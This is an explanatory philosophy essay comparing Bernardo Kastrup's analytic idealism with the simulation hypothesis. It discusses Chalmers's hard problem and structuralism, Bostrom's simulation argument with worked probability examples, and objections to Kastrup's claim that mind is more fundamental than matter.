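# Bernardo Kastrup's Idealism and the Simulation Hypothesis

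## What are idealists, materialists and simulation theorists disagreeing about?

Analytic idealism is the philosopher Bernardo Kastrup's theory that reality consists of one universal consciousness, and that matter is how its activity looks to the living beings within it. The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we live in a computer simulation. Kastrup's theory is about what everything ultimately is, while the simulation hypothesis is about where our particular world comes from, and those who discuss it usually assume that the world outside the simulation is an ordinary material one. People easily mistake one idea for a version of the other because both imply that the world we perceive is not the bottom level of reality.

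### Consciousness and the hard problem

In the dispute between idealists and materialists, "consciousness" means felt experience, such as the smell of mothballs or the sound of a clarinet. A being is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be that being, as the philosopher Thomas Nagel put it. In everyday speech the word can also mean being awake, paying attention or being able to report one's thoughts.

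Both examples come from the philosopher David Chalmers, who in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995) separated the "easy" problems of consciousness from the hard one. The easy problems are to explain how a mind tells stimuli apart, combines information, controls behaviour and reports on its own states. Chalmers thought they might take a century or two to solve, but that we know what a solution would look like, because we explain such functions by finding the mechanisms that perform them. The hard problem is to explain why any physical process comes with experience at all. For instance, when light of a certain wavelength reaches the eye, the visual system registers and categorises it. We can ask why this processing also involves a sensation of vivid red, when it might have happened without any experience.

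Chalmers compares explaining consciousness with explaining genes. Someone who accepts the full story of how DNA stores and transmits hereditary information, but complains that nobody has explained how DNA is a *gene*, has misunderstood the word, since a gene is whatever stores and transmits that information. Someone who accepts a full account of how the brain discriminates and reports colours, but still asks why there is an experience of colour, does not seem to be making the same mistake. Chalmers applies the point to Francis Crick and Christof Koch's theory that consciousness rests on neural oscillations of 35 to 75 hertz in the cerebral cortex. The oscillations might explain how the brain joins an object's colour and shape into one percept, but why the joining should feel like anything is still an open question.

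Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, deny that there is a hard problem. They hold that explaining the mind's functions leaves nothing else to explain. Chalmers replies that experience is what a theory of consciousness has to explain, so a theory that leaves it out is not about consciousness. This dispute matters because the hard problem is one of the main reasons people give for looking beyond materialism.

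### Matter first or mind first

Materialism is the view that reality is fundamentally non-mental and that minds arise from it. For a materialist, a toothache is ultimately an event in nerve cells, which consist of particles that feel nothing. Many philosophers prefer the word "physicalism", which Otto Neurath and Rudolf Carnap introduced in the 1930s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) treats the two words as interchangeable.

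Materialists accept that minds, courts of law and poems exist. The philosopher David Lewis used an analogy to explain how such things fit into a purely physical world. An image made only of dots on a grid can be symmetrical or cluttered, but two images can't differ in symmetry unless they differ in at least one dot. If materialism is true, the physical facts are like the dots and the mental facts are like the symmetry, so no world could match ours in every physical respect and differ from it mentally.

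This matching is necessary for materialism, but probably not sufficient. A philosopher could accept Lewis's rule and still reject materialism, by holding that mental facts differ in kind from physical facts but that the physical facts guarantee them in every possible world. For a similar reason, the correlation between experiences and brain states does not settle the matter. Kastrup accepts the correlation but interprets brain activity as what experience looks like from outside.

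Idealism is the view that reality is fundamentally mental and that we should explain matter in terms of mind. A mountain in a dream consists only of the dreamer's experience. Idealists think real mountains also consist of something mental, though not necessarily something in your mind or mine. In *Idealism and the Mind-Body Problem*, Chalmers defines idealism by replacing "physical" with "mental" in the definition of physicalism.

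Dualism and panpsychism fall between materialism and idealism. Dualists hold that mind and matter are both fundamental. Panpsychists hold that some basic physical entities have experiences, and these entities may or may not consist entirely of their experiences. Chalmers remembers hearing as a student that one starts as a materialist, then becomes a dualist, then a panpsychist, and ends up as an idealist. He says he has taken the first two steps and seriously considered the third.

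### Berkeley's idealism and the idealism of a single mind

Many readers take "idealism" to mean the doctrine of the eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley, who held that "to be is to be perceived" (*esse est percipi*). On this view, a tree is nothing more than the way it appears to those who perceive it.

That makes it hard to explain how a tree in an empty courtyard, or a rock on Mars, can exist when nobody perceives it. Berkeley answered that God perceives what people do not. Later philosophers in his tradition tried to do without God. They held that to say there is a rock on Mars is to say that anyone who went to the right spot would have the experience of a rock. Chalmers thinks that this appeal to possible experiences leaves too much unexplained. A table looks one way from the door and a related way from the window, and tomorrow it will look much the same. We ordinarily explain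 this by supposing that one table causes all these experiences. Someone who says the table consists of the experiences cannot also say that it causes them, and is left with an enormous number of separate facts that happen to fit together.

Chalmers lists Kastrup as a "cosmic idealist", someone who takes one mind, belonging to the universe as a whole, to be fundamental. Other idealists take the minds of tiny entities such as quarks, or of creatures like ourselves, to be fundamental. On the cosmic view, a rock on Mars exists even if no person or animal ever perceives it, because a state of the cosmic mind underlies it. That mind's states need only have the same structure as the physical states that science describes, so it doesn't have to see a rock there. Physics then correctly describes how the world behaves, and the idealist adds a claim about what it is that behaves that way.

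Chalmers calls such views "realist" idealism, and observes that the familiar objections to idealism are mostly objections to Berkeley's sort. A survey of philosophers that Chalmers and David Bourget published in 2014 blurred the distinction by offering idealism as an *alternative* to realism about the external world (4.3% chose it), which left realist idealists with no obvious option. Chalmers now takes the blame for the wording. He thinks that every version of idealism faces serious challenges, but finds cosmic idealism the most promising.

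### Bernardo Kastrup

Kastrup, born in Brazil in 1974 and now a Dutch citizen, took a doctorate in computer engineering at Eindhoven in 2001 and a second one, in philosophy, at Radboud University Nijmegen in 2019. He has worked at the particle physics laboratory CERN, at Philips and at the chip-equipment maker ASML. He now heads the Essentia Foundation, a Dutch non-profit that publishes work in favour of idealism, and is the founder and chief executive of Euclyd, which designs AI hardware. Investors put more than €200 million into Euclyd in September 2026 (Deutscher, *Euclyd raises $230M+ to develop chips for AI agents*, 2026). Kastrup denies that computers of the kind he builds will ever be conscious.

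Chalmers names Kastrup as one of several authors in the "recent stirrings" of idealism, some of whom were publishing on it before Kastrup's first books came out in 2011. Kastrup therefore overstates his role when he credits his work, on his own website, with setting off the modern revival of idealism. But he has reached a wider audience outside universities than most of the others.

### Three claims that share the word "simulation"

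The word "simulation", like "idealism", is used in different senses. In the simulation hypothesis proper, a computer in another world runs ours, much as a computer in a weather office runs a model of a storm. Everything we can observe would then result from that computer's operations. Our simulators may be simulated themselves, but the series is usually supposed to end in an unsimulated world that contains the first simulating computer, which philosophers call base reality. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *On whether we're living in a simulation*, adds that a universe able to run ours would presumably be larger, meaning that a full description of it would take more bits and more operations.

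Many neuroscientists use "simulation" to mean a model of the world that the brain builds. The brain has no direct access to the world; it receives electrical signals from the sense organs, predicts what is causing them, and corrects the prediction as further signals arrive. We experience the resulting model. *Simulated selves in a simulated world* (Haas, 2023) surveys the evidence, including the rubber-hand illusion. An experimenter hides a volunteer's left hand, places a rubber one in view and strokes it with a brush. The volunteer soon starts to feel the strokes on the rubber hand. The illusion is good evidence that the brain constructs our sense of which limbs are ours, but it is not evidence that we live in a computer simulation, because the brain doing the modelling is part of the world it models.

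Idealists and materialists can both accept the account of the brain as a model-builder. Haas writes as a materialist. The cognitive psychologist Donald Hoffman compares perception to a computer desktop, whose icons help the user but look nothing like the circuits behind them. He has gone on to argue that the world behind the icons consists entirely of conscious agents.

"Simulation" is also used for the idea that reality is pure information. On this view, which philosophers call digital physics, the world consists of bits, or of the computation that transforms them, with nothing underneath. A simulation in the ordinary sense needs outside hardware to run on, but digital physics posits none. The physicist John Wheeler's slogan "it from bit", which Chalmers discusses in *Reality+*, is the best-known expression of this line of thought.

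The claim about a computer in another world is the main subject from here on, and "simulation hypothesis" always means that claim.

### Two questions and four possible worlds

Whether our world is simulated is a separate question from whether mind or matter is fundamental, so four combinations of answers are possible. If a computer runs our world, it might be a material object in a material universe. Or, if idealists are right about base reality, it might be the outward appearance of something mental, like everything else there. If no computer runs our world, materialists and idealists would still disagree as they do today.

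| | Matter is fundamental | Mind is fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| **No computer runs our world** | The physical universe around us is the bottom level. Brains evolved in it, and experience arises from brains. Most materialists believe this. | The universe around us is the appearance of a mental reality, and no machine stands behind it. This is Kastrup's position. |
| **A computer runs our world** | A physical computer in a physical base reality produces our world. On the usual version, its computations also produce our minds. | A computer in another world produces ours, but that other world, computer included, is itself the appearance of a mental reality. |

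A dualist or a panpsychist would want more columns, and each box allows different accounts of where our minds come from. Still, the table shows what a given discovery could establish. Proof that a computer runs our world would move us from the upper row to the lower one, but it would not help us choose a column. A purely physical solution to the hard problem would favour the left-hand column and leave the row undecided.

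People run the two questions together partly, I suspect most readers would agree, because the answers can sound so alike.

Chalmers (2024), in *The Simulation Hypothesis*, holds that if we are in a simulation, the objects around us are real. If we learned that a computer runs our world, we would learn something unexpected about what tables are, but tables would still exist. Realist idealists similarly claim that a table exists when nobody is looking and has a surprising nature. But the claim that the table is fundamentally a computation differs from the claim that it is fundamentally mental, and someone could accept either one without the other.

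The lower right-hand box also represents a published view. The foundation that Kastrup heads has published a long essay called *Fictions and simulations: The case for idealism* (2022).

The questions are separate, but an argument about one can depend on an answer to the other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument for taking the simulation hypothesis seriously assumes that the right computation would produce conscious minds. Kastrup rejects that assumption, so anyone who agrees with him about consciousness cannot use Bostrom's argument to support the position in the lower right-hand box, and would need another reason to think that a computer runs our world.

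## What does the simulation hypothesis claim, and where does it rely on materialism?

Bostrom published the simulation argument in 2003, in a paper called *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* The argument does not conclude that we live in a simulation. Bostrom concludes only that at least one of these three claims is true:

- Nearly all civilisations like ours die out before they can simulate whole populations of conscious people.
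- Nearly all civilisations that gain this ability make almost no use of it.
- We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

Someone who is sure that humanity will destroy itself can therefore accept the argument and reject the simulation hypothesis. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, also separates the argument from the old philosophical worry that an evil demon might be deceiving us, which starts from the fact that we can't rule the demon out. Bostrom instead starts from ordinary beliefs about the world, adds some predictions about future computers, and tries to show that anyone who holds those beliefs should accept one of the three claims.

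### How the argument works

Bostrom begins by assuming substrate independence, the claim that consciousness depends on the pattern of processing and not on the material that carries it out. If this is true, a silicon computer running the right program would be conscious. Bostrom needs only a fairly modest version of the claim, that copying a brain's processing in fine detail, perhaps synapse by synapse, would reproduce its experience. He does not assume that every program that behaves like a person is conscious, and his version has to be true only in our world, not in every possible world.

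Bostrom then estimates how much computing the copying would take. Simulating one human brain would take an estimated 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. About 100 billion people have lived, for perhaps 50 years each, and a year has roughly 30 million seconds, so simulating all their brains would take between 10³⁴ and 10³⁷ operations. (Bostrom's paper has 10³³ to 10³⁶, apparently a multiplication error, but the difference doesn't affect his conclusion.) A computer with the mass of a large planet might manage 10⁴² operations per second, so it could simulate humanity's entire mental history in less than a thousandth of a second. Bostrom calls this an ancestor simulation. Simulating the surroundings would take more computing, though simulators could leave out any detail that nobody inspects.

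The next step is to count people. Suppose that a fraction *p* of civilisations like ours reach technological maturity, that a fraction *q* of those take an interest in ancestor simulations, and that each interested civilisation runs *n* of them on average. For every original history there will then be *pqn* simulated ones. If each history contains about the same number of people, that number cancels out, and the fraction of people who are simulated is

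*F* = *pqn* / (*pqn* + 1)

The planet-sized computer suggests that *n* could be enormous. If so, *F* is close to 1 unless *p* or *q* is close to zero, and these three possibilities are Bostrom's three claims.

The cancelling assumes that civilisations that go on to run simulations had, on average, about as many people beforehand as civilisations that never do. If the first group had tiny populations and the second had vast ones, most people could be unsimulated even if simulations greatly outnumbered original histories. Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki published two possible repairs in 2011. According to Bostrom's annotated bibliography of the debate, *The Simulation Argument*, each preserves the original conclusion.

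Even if most people are simulated, you need a further principle to conclude that you probably are, which Bostrom calls a "bland" principle of indifference. If you know that a fraction *F* of people with experiences like yours are simulated, and you have no other information about whether you are, your confidence that you are simulated should equal *F*. Bostrom gives an analogy from genetics. If 60% of people carry a DNA sequence that has no noticeable effect, and you have never had your genome read, you should be 60% confident that you carry it.

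We might be living before anyone has built a simulation, as a common reply says, but simulated people who seem to live in the early twenty-first century would think so too. Bostrom points out that if everyone in this position guesses that they live early, nearly everyone guesses wrong. The philosopher Brian Weatherson was willing to accept that simulated people greatly outnumber the rest, but he thought that none of the four readings of the indifference principle he examined could support the last step. Bostrom answered that Weatherson had misread the principle. They disagree about evidence, and neither needs a view about mind and matter to argue his side.

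In 2003 Bostrom suggested dividing one's confidence roughly evenly among the three claims. He now gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" but declines to name a number, partly because a number would look more precise than the evidence allows. He observes that many people who accept the argument find it obvious which claim is true, but they disagree about which. If our own civilisation comes close to technological maturity with no fatal danger in sight, the claim about extinction becomes less likely and the other two more likely.

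### A worked example

Suppose that 1% of civilisations reach maturity, that 1% of those run ancestor simulations, and that each of these runs a million. Then *pqn* is 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100, so there are 100 simulated histories for every original one. The simulated fraction is 100/101, or about 99%, so under the indifference principle you should be about 99% confident that you are simulated. The fraction is high despite the two 1% figures because each civilisation that runs simulations runs so many.

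All of this assumes substrate independence. If you give it a 10% chance of being true, and think that nobody could be simulated if it is false, your confidence that you are simulated falls to 10% of 99%, or 9.9%. If each civilisation ran a trillion simulations instead of a million, that figure would rise only to almost exactly 10%.

This calculation assumes that your own existence is no evidence for hypotheses on which there are more observers. Some philosophers think that it is evidence. In the example, there are 101 times as many people if substrate independence is true as there are if it is false. On their view, the fact that you exist at all should therefore raise your confidence in substrate independence from 10% to about 92%, and you should be about 91% confident that you are simulated. The two approaches give very different results when substrate independence is in doubt:

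| Initial confidence in substrate independence | Chance you are simulated, if your existence is no evidence | Chance you are simulated, if your existence favours more observers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 10% | 91% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |

Bostrom rejects the rule behind the right-hand column. In his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), he imagines a philosopher who learns that two theories of the cosmos fit the data equally well, but that one predicts a trillion times as many observers. It seems absurd that the philosopher could then tell physicists that this theory is almost certainly true and that the experiment to decide between the two is unnecessary, yet the rule allows it. If the rule is wrong, anyone who doubts substrate independence has a reason to doubt the simulation hypothesis, however many simulations there are.

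### Does the argument need materialism?

Substrate independence does not presuppose materialism, because it concerns which systems have minds rather than what minds ultimately are. A dualist can hold that a law of nature attaches experience to any system with the right organisation, whatever the system is made of. Chalmers proposed a principle of this kind in 1995, in the paper that set out the hard problem.

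Materialists do not have to accept substrate independence either. The philosopher John Searle held that consciousness depends on the specific biology of the brain, which a program does not have. Searle disliked the label "materialist", but he thought that minds arise from something non-mental. In an abstract in *The Simulation Argument*, the philosopher Barry Dainton remarks that many dualists and materialists believe computers cannot sustain consciousness.

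Bostrom's argument therefore needs substrate independence but not materialism. The simulation hypothesis itself does not need even substrate independence, because the people in a simulation don't all have to be programs. Chalmers uses "pure sim" for someone whose brain is part of the simulation, and "biosim" for a flesh-and-blood creature connected to one. A biosim could be conscious even if no program could be. Neo in the film *The Matrix* is a biosim, since his body floats in a pod while a computer feeds signals to his brain.

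Dainton argues that even if computers cannot be conscious, it may still be very likely that we are living simulated lives. But Bostrom's estimates do not apply to that case. By those estimates, a mature civilisation could run huge numbers of simulated brains with few resources, whereas each simulated life in Dainton's case needs a living brain and someone to look after it. In *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*, Summers and Arvan (2021) similarly argue that if panpsychism is true, we could perhaps live in a simulation only as brains in vats, and that it is then unlikely that we do. They think the same holds for panqualityism, the view that basic physical entities have qualities such as redness even if nobody experiences them.

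The argument also leaves open what base reality is made of. Bostrom considers the objection that if we are in a simulation, all our evidence about computers comes from simulated physics and may not apply to the world outside it. He replies that if we are not in a simulation, the evidence is good and the argument works, and if we are in one, the third claim is already true, so the conclusion holds either way. This is a fair defence, but it leaves a simulated person knowing very little about base reality beyond the fact that it contains at least one simulation.

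Bostrom says the simulators would be "naturalistic entities", subject to the laws of nature at their own level and neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. That distinguishes them from the God of traditional religion, but it doesn't commit Bostrom to materialism about their world, since realist idealists also believe in laws of nature. He even allows that an infinite deity might have created the simulators.

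On the usual materialist reading of the simulation hypothesis, base reality is physical, and computation produces the minds inside the simulation. Bostrom assumes that computation can produce minds, and his argument does not support the claim that base reality is physical.

### Chalmers on what a simulated world would be

In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, an essay for the film's official website, Chalmers (2003) argues that the tables in a simulated world would be real. He divides the hypothesis into claims about creation, computation and minds, and tries to show that each is compatible with our ordinary beliefs about tables.

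The claim about creation is that beings outside our space and time made the physical world. Many religious people believe something like this and still believe that tables exist. The claim about computation is that beneath quarks and electrons are bits, which change according to some algorithm. Chalmers thinks that electrons would still exist if we discovered that they consist of bits, just as molecules still exist now that we know they consist of atoms. The claim about minds is that our minds are outside the physical world we perceive and exchange signals with it. Descartes believed roughly this while also believing that he had a body.

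Chalmers argues that these claims, combined with the claim that the creators designed the computation to simulate a world, describe someone who has been in the Matrix since birth. Such a person would have some surprising things to learn about the universe, but would be right about most everyday matters.

Chalmers rejects the obvious objection that a simulation of a table is not a table. He answers that any computation detailed enough to simulate our physics could turn out to be what underlies our physics. If we discovered such a computation beneath the electrons, we would not decide whether electrons exist based on what runs it or whether somebody built it as a simulation. He adds that the computation must cause our experiences in the right way, so a simulation with nobody connected to it is merely a simulation.

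The claim about minds implies that dualism is true in a world like Neo's. No scientist inside the simulation could find Neo's mind by studying the simulated physics, even if his mind is an ordinary brain in the world outside. A surgeon in the simulation who opened Neo's skull would still expect to see a brain, so Chalmers supposes that the simulation contains a copy that stays synchronized with the original. Materialism could therefore still be true of base reality even if we discovered that our minds are not part of our physical world.

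The claim about minds does not apply to pure sims. The creators simulate brains along with everything else, and minds arise within the simulation if computation is enough for consciousness. In the essay, Chalmers stays neutral on whether it is. He thinks Bostrom's argument applies more directly to pure sims because they would be much easier to run.

Chalmers later developed the position in *Reality+*. In *The Matrix*, a child tells Neo that "there is no spoon". Chalmers replies that there is a spoon, and that it is digital. On his view, if we are in a simulation, a table is made of atoms, and the atoms are made of bits. The table is then a pattern in a computer, and it affects other patterns and, eventually, us.

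Simulated and unsimulated tables are still different kinds of thing. If our world is unsimulated, the tables in a simulation on your laptop are only virtual ones. Words such as "table" and "hair" refer to whatever their users have been dealing with all along. Neo's real head is bald, but his word "hair" has always referred to digital hair, so he is right to think he has hair. Someone who entered a simulation only yesterday still uses words to refer to things in the outside world, so if they are in a simulated Las Vegas and think they are in Las Vegas, they are mistaken.

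In Chalmers's view, simulated tables are made of bits, and those bits depend on something in the creators' world that carries out the computation, as voltages do in our own computers. His view therefore doesn't require digital physics, in which nothing underlies the bits. It also leaves open the ultimate nature of whatever carries out the computation. Chalmers even counts Berkeley's theory as a version of the simulation hypothesis, with the mind of God in place of the computer.

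Bostrom thinks that if we live in a simulation, the world we experience is one part of reality, and the computer and the civilisation that built it are other parts. He thinks that saying the simulated world isn't "really real" makes nothing clearer.

### Structuralism

In *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism*, Chalmers explains why a pattern in a computer could count as a table. Structuralism about the physical world is the view that statements about physical things are equivalent to statements about structure, meaning how things are arranged and how they affect one another and our experience. For example, a structuralist takes "a brick has mass" to mean just that the brick has whatever property makes objects hard to push and attracts them to one another.

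The philosopher Frank Ramsey devised a way to apply this treatment to a whole theory. We write the theory as *T*(mass), then replace it with the sentence "there is a property φ such that *T*(φ)", which describes everything mass does without using the word "mass". Chalmers suggests we can do the same for charge, distance and the other terms of physics.

Chalmers then argues that a sufficiently detailed simulation has all the structure of the world it copies. Each object has a matching data structure in the computer, and when one object affects another, its data structure affects the other's. If statements about physical things are statements about structure, those that are true in an unsimulated world will also be true in a matching simulation. Chalmers limits this to *positive* statements, because a simulation also contains extra things, such as the computer's processor. "There is a table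 here" would be true in both worlds, but "nothing exists beyond the physical universe" might be true only in the unsimulated one.

A theory that described only the world's mathematical structure would tell us almost nothing except how many things exist. The mathematician Max Newman showed in 1928 that if a collection contains enough objects, we can always define relations among them that fit any pattern we like. For example, someone could pair the grains in a heap of sand with the buildings of Paris, but the heap would not then contain a simulated Paris. Chalmers avoids this problem by counting causes and laws as part of structure and by restricting structure to reasonably natural properties.

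Structuralists also have to explain why a perfect simulation of the Empire State Building would not weigh 331 million kilograms. Chalmers answers that "mass" refers to the property that plays the role of mass in *our* world. If our world is unsimulated, that property is non-digital, and the real building has it but the simulated one does not. The simulated building instead has virtual mass, a different property that plays the same role inside the computer. If our world is itself simulated, mass is already a digital property.

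The main objection to structuralism is that there is more to the physical world than structure, and critics often use space as their example. Two records in a computer's memory can affect each other exactly as two chairs three metres apart would, but the records are not three metres apart. Jonathan Vogel, a critic whom Chalmers answers, argues that real distance differs importantly from anything that represents it in a simulation. For instance, the distance from London to Rome cannot be greater than the distance from London to Paris plus the distance from Paris to Rome, and this looks like a necessary truth. The corresponding numbers in a simulation satisfy the rule only because of how the program is written, and a programmer could change the program.

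Chalmers replies that we would accept similar surprises in an unsimulated world. If physicists found that mass is not fundamental, or that the laws of gravity hold only under certain conditions, we would not conclude that nothing has mass. Some physicists already take seriously the idea that space emerges from something non-spatial, and they don't think this would mean that distances don't exist. On Chalmers's view, "three metres" refers to whatever relation causes our experiences of things being three metres apart.

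This is a good answer to the complaint that simulated distance isn't fundamental. It is less persuasive against someone who thinks we know what distance is, as well as what it does, because Chalmers's account of the word assumes we don't know what distance is. Chalmers notes that the philosophers Terence Horgan and Christopher Peacocke reject the claim that simulated objects would be real.

Other people's minds are a separate difficulty, because a simulation might reproduce your neighbour's body and behaviour without reproducing any experience. Chalmers accepts this, but answers that your beliefs about tables would be true even if nobody else were conscious. Helton (2023) objects that structuralism cannot secure our knowledge of other minds, even with a functionalist theory of mind, and so preserves far less of our knowledge of the world than we would hope.

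Cosmic idealists also hold that the right structure is enough for rocks and tables to exist. Anyone who denies that there are real distances inside a computer can therefore ask them how there could be real distances inside a mind.

### Chalmers on consciousness

Chalmers accepts that tables might be made of bits, but he is not a materialist about consciousness. His structuralism applies to the physical world, and it uses experience to help define physical terms rather than defining experience in terms of structure. He has also used structuralism in an argument against materialism. He argues that physics describes only structure and that no description of structure implies that anything is conscious, so physics cannot fully account for consciousness.

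In *Chalmers v Chalmers*, Stoljar describes dualism as the main element of Chalmers's philosophy of mind and argues that it is inconsistent with his structuralism. In *Spatiotemporal Functionalism v. The Conceivability of Zombies*, Chalmers denies that dualism and structuralism conflict, at least as philosophers usually understand them.

Space seems to pose a problem for Chalmers's case against materialism, which relies on the idea that we can conceive of "zombies", creatures physically identical to us but without experiences. If nothing counts as space unless it causes spatial experiences, a world of zombies would contain no space, so it could not be physically identical to ours. The distinction between mass and virtual mass suggests a solution. If "space" refers to whatever *in fact* causes our spatial experiences, that same thing could exist in the zombies' world without causing any experience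 there.

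## Why does Kastrup think mind is more fundamental than matter?

Kastrup, like Chalmers, thinks physics cannot account for consciousness. He adds that we should never have expected it to, because we know directly that experience exists and only infer that matter does. He also claims that idealism is the simpler theory.

### Experience first, matter second

Kastrup, in *Conflating Abstraction with Empirical Observation*, a 2018 paper in the journal *Constructivist Foundations*, attacks the idea that idealism and materialism are mirror images. Idealists explain matter in terms of mind and materialists explain mind in terms of matter, so the two tasks may look equally hard. Kastrup thinks the materialist's task is much harder. His argument runs roughly as follows:

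1. We know directly that experience exists.
2. Nobody observes matter outside the mind. We infer that it exists, because it would explain certain patterns in our experience.
3. Each inference beyond experience lowers the confidence we ought to have.
4. We should therefore be less confident that matter exists than that mind does.
5. Materialists explain what we know best in terms of something we know less well. Idealists do not.
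6. We should infer things beyond experience only if we cannot explain our observations without them.
7. So if idealists can explain everything that materialists can, we should prefer idealism.

The conclusion begins with "if" because Kastrup concedes that the argument does not by itself establish idealism. He would also have to show that idealists can explain what we observe, which he tries to do in other papers.

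Three patterns lead people to believe in matter. Brain activity correlates with reported experience, so alcohol or a blow to the head changes what a person feels. We all seem to live in the same world, and that world carries on regardless of what we want. Kastrup accepts that matter outside our minds would explain all three patterns. But he points out that we dream of tables when there are none in front of us, so seeing tables is not enough to show that matter exists.

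Kastrup's first premise requires only that you know how things look to you, so optical illusions don't refute it, though they may seem to show that experience is less reliable than theory. In one well-known picture, two squares of a chequerboard are the same grey, but one looks much darker because of the squares around it. Kastrup answers that perception also corrects the mistake, because if you slide one square next to the other, you see that they match. This answer assumes that the square kept its colour while it moved. But his premise doesn't depend on the answer, since you can be wrong about a square's shade and still know how it looks to you.

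### Levels of abstraction and epistemic symmetry

Kastrup sorts our beliefs into levels by how far they are from experience. We begin with experience itself, then suppose that there is a material world whose objects correspond to our perceptions, so that a ball that looks bigger than another really is bigger. Next we try to explain why these objects behave as they do. For instance, we say that matter has electric charge to explain why rubbed amber attracts chaff. We don't perceive charge itself, only attraction and repulsion, just as we feel weight and resistance to a push rather than mass. Superstring theorists go one level further when they explain such properties by the vibrations of tiny strings.

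| Level | What we believe in | Kastrup's example of a pair of opposites |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Feelings and perceptions | Love and fear |
| First level of abstraction | A material world that corresponds to our perceptions | Big and small |
| Second level of abstraction | Properties that explain how matter behaves | Positive and negative charge |

Kastrup calls two concepts *epistemically symmetrical* if knowing whether one applies tells you whether the other does. "Alive" and "dead" are symmetrical, because a doctor who knows that a patient is alive also knows that the patient isn't dead. A negative feeling and a positive charge are not symmetrical, because you can tell by introspection whether you feel sad, but you have to infer a charge from the way things move. Kastrup holds that concepts can be symmetrical only if they belong to the same level, and that mind and matter do not.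 He concludes that mind and matter aren't true opposites, any more than water and ripples are, and that there is no reason to expect a "hard problem of matter" to match the hard problem of consciousness.

Some of Kastrup's own examples fail his test. A neutron has no charge, so a particle that isn't positive need not be negative. The philosopher Itay Shani, in a commentary that the journal printed with the paper, objects to the definition for the same reason, noting that black and white are opposites though many things are neither. Kastrup replies that he chose a definition to suit his subject, since people today treat everything as either mental or material.

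Shani also observes that Descartes believed he knew his mind better than his body, yet still held that they are different kinds of thing. How we learn about two things does not tell us how they are related. There might also be a hard problem of matter for reasons unrelated to opposites. Many philosophers doubt that an idealist can account for causation or the nature of space, and if they are right, explaining matter in terms of mind is a hard problem too. Shani is more optimistic about this. The appeal to symmetry therefore adds little support to Kastrup's case, which depends mostly on his claims about confidence.

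### Could matter come first even if we learn of it second?

Shani argues that when Kastrup calls matter an abstraction of mind, he overlooks the distinction between matter and our concept of it. The concept may depend on mind while matter itself, if it exists, does not, just as glaciers existed before people had a concept of them. G. E. Moore and Bertrand Russell made this objection to Berkeley early in the twentieth century, and Shani finds it bewildering that Kastrup doesn't discuss it.

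In his printed response, Kastrup agrees that it would be a glaring fallacy to infer that matter depends on mind because the concept of matter does. He says he never meant to argue this. When he called matter an abstraction, he was referring to the concept, and his point was that the concept is our only access to matter, so we should doubt whether anything corresponds to that concept.

This reply undermines one of Kastrup's arguments in the original paper. He had argued that materialists fall into a paradox because they try to reduce mind to mind's own abstractions, and he had traced the hard problem to this paradox. Once we separate matter from the concept of matter, the paradox disappears. Materialists say that matter gave rise to minds, and that some of those minds later formed a concept of matter. It isn't odd to explain something we know well by something we know less well. For example,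 you are more certain that you exist than that your great-great-grandmother did, but her existence still helps explain yours.

The claim about confidence holds, because adding a further claim to "experience exists" can never make the whole more probable. Someone who believes in experience and matter therefore takes more of a risk of being wrong than someone who believes only in experience. But Kastrup also believes in a universal consciousness, and we are no more directly aware of that than we are of other people's pain. He can say that he is extending a kind of thing we already know, whereas materialists introduce a new kind. This is an advantage, but a smaller one than the advantage of certainty over inference, since both theories go far beyond what anyone knows directly.

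Kastrup also appeals to philosophers of science, such as Bas van Fraassen, who think we should not conclude that electrons exist just because theories about them make good predictions. This helps him less than he suggests, because van Fraassen's caution applies to things too small or faint for us to observe. He accepts that observable objects, such as tables, exist.

Sebastian Kletzl, another of the commentators, denies that the existence of matter is a hypothesis, because nothing would count as evidence against it. If a voice in his head announced that a demon had deceived him about matter, Kletzl would doubt his sanity before he doubted matter. Kastrup answers that Kletzl is applying a test for scientific hypotheses to a philosophical one. He says we have to judge a claim about what nature is by its simplicity, its consistency and the confidence it deserves, which makes accepting it what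 he calls an educated judgement call.

Someone could refuse to treat abstractions as the basic reality, as Kastrup does, without accepting idealism. Robert Prentner agrees that experience comes first in the order of knowledge, but notes that Alfred North Whitehead, who described the world as made up of processes, also refused to treat abstractions as basic.

### Is "mind" any less theoretical than "matter"?

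When you reach for a cup, you are a living body doing something. You don't first notice a mental event and then a physical one. The philosopher Konrad Werner thinks we all start here, and that we arrive at both "mind" and "matter" by isolating one aspect of this activity. If so, the two are equally theoretical, and we have no reason to begin with mind.

Werner says that describing ourselves in terms of mind is a choice. Kastrup replies that Werner confuses mind with the concept of mind, and asks where anyone makes such a choice if not in a mind.

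Shani drew the same distinction on behalf of matter, and a materialist can also fairly say that the concept of matter is theoretical but matter isn't. Still, you could be wrong about matter if you were dreaming, while it is hard to see how you could be wrong that you are experiencing something now. Kastrup therefore has good reason to say that experience is given.

Chris Fields, a scientist who works on perception, accepts that momentary experiences are given, such as this pain or that patch of green, but Kastrup needs more than that. He defines mind as the ground of experience, something that lasts through time, holds one experience while comparing it with another, and draws conclusions. We don't find any of this in a single moment. According to Fields, we infer it because our experiences seem coherent.

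Kastrup answers that experiences are nothing over and above mind, just as a dance is nothing over and above the dancer in motion, so if experiences are given, mind is too. But a dancer exists before and after the dance, and you couldn't learn that from glimpsing one step. Likewise, the universal consciousness is supposed to have existed long before any living beings, and no one's present experience reveals that.

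Fields also objects that Kastrup takes time for granted when he calls experiences "excitations" of mind, as if mind were a vibrating string. Kastrup accepts that the word is a metaphor. He says that, as far as we know directly, space and time are themselves qualities of experience. On his view, for instance, the past is a quality of memories.

### The hard problem and the coloured dots

In *The Universe in Consciousness*, Kastrup (2018) bases a separate argument on the hard problem of consciousness. He says physics gives us no more reason to link one direction of a particle's spin with coldness and the other with warmth than to do the reverse.

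Kastrup borrows what he considers the best version of the argument from the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg. Rosenberg says that physics deals only in "bare differences", whereas Chalmers says that it describes only structure. For example, we define positive charge by how positively charged things behave differently from negatively charged ones.

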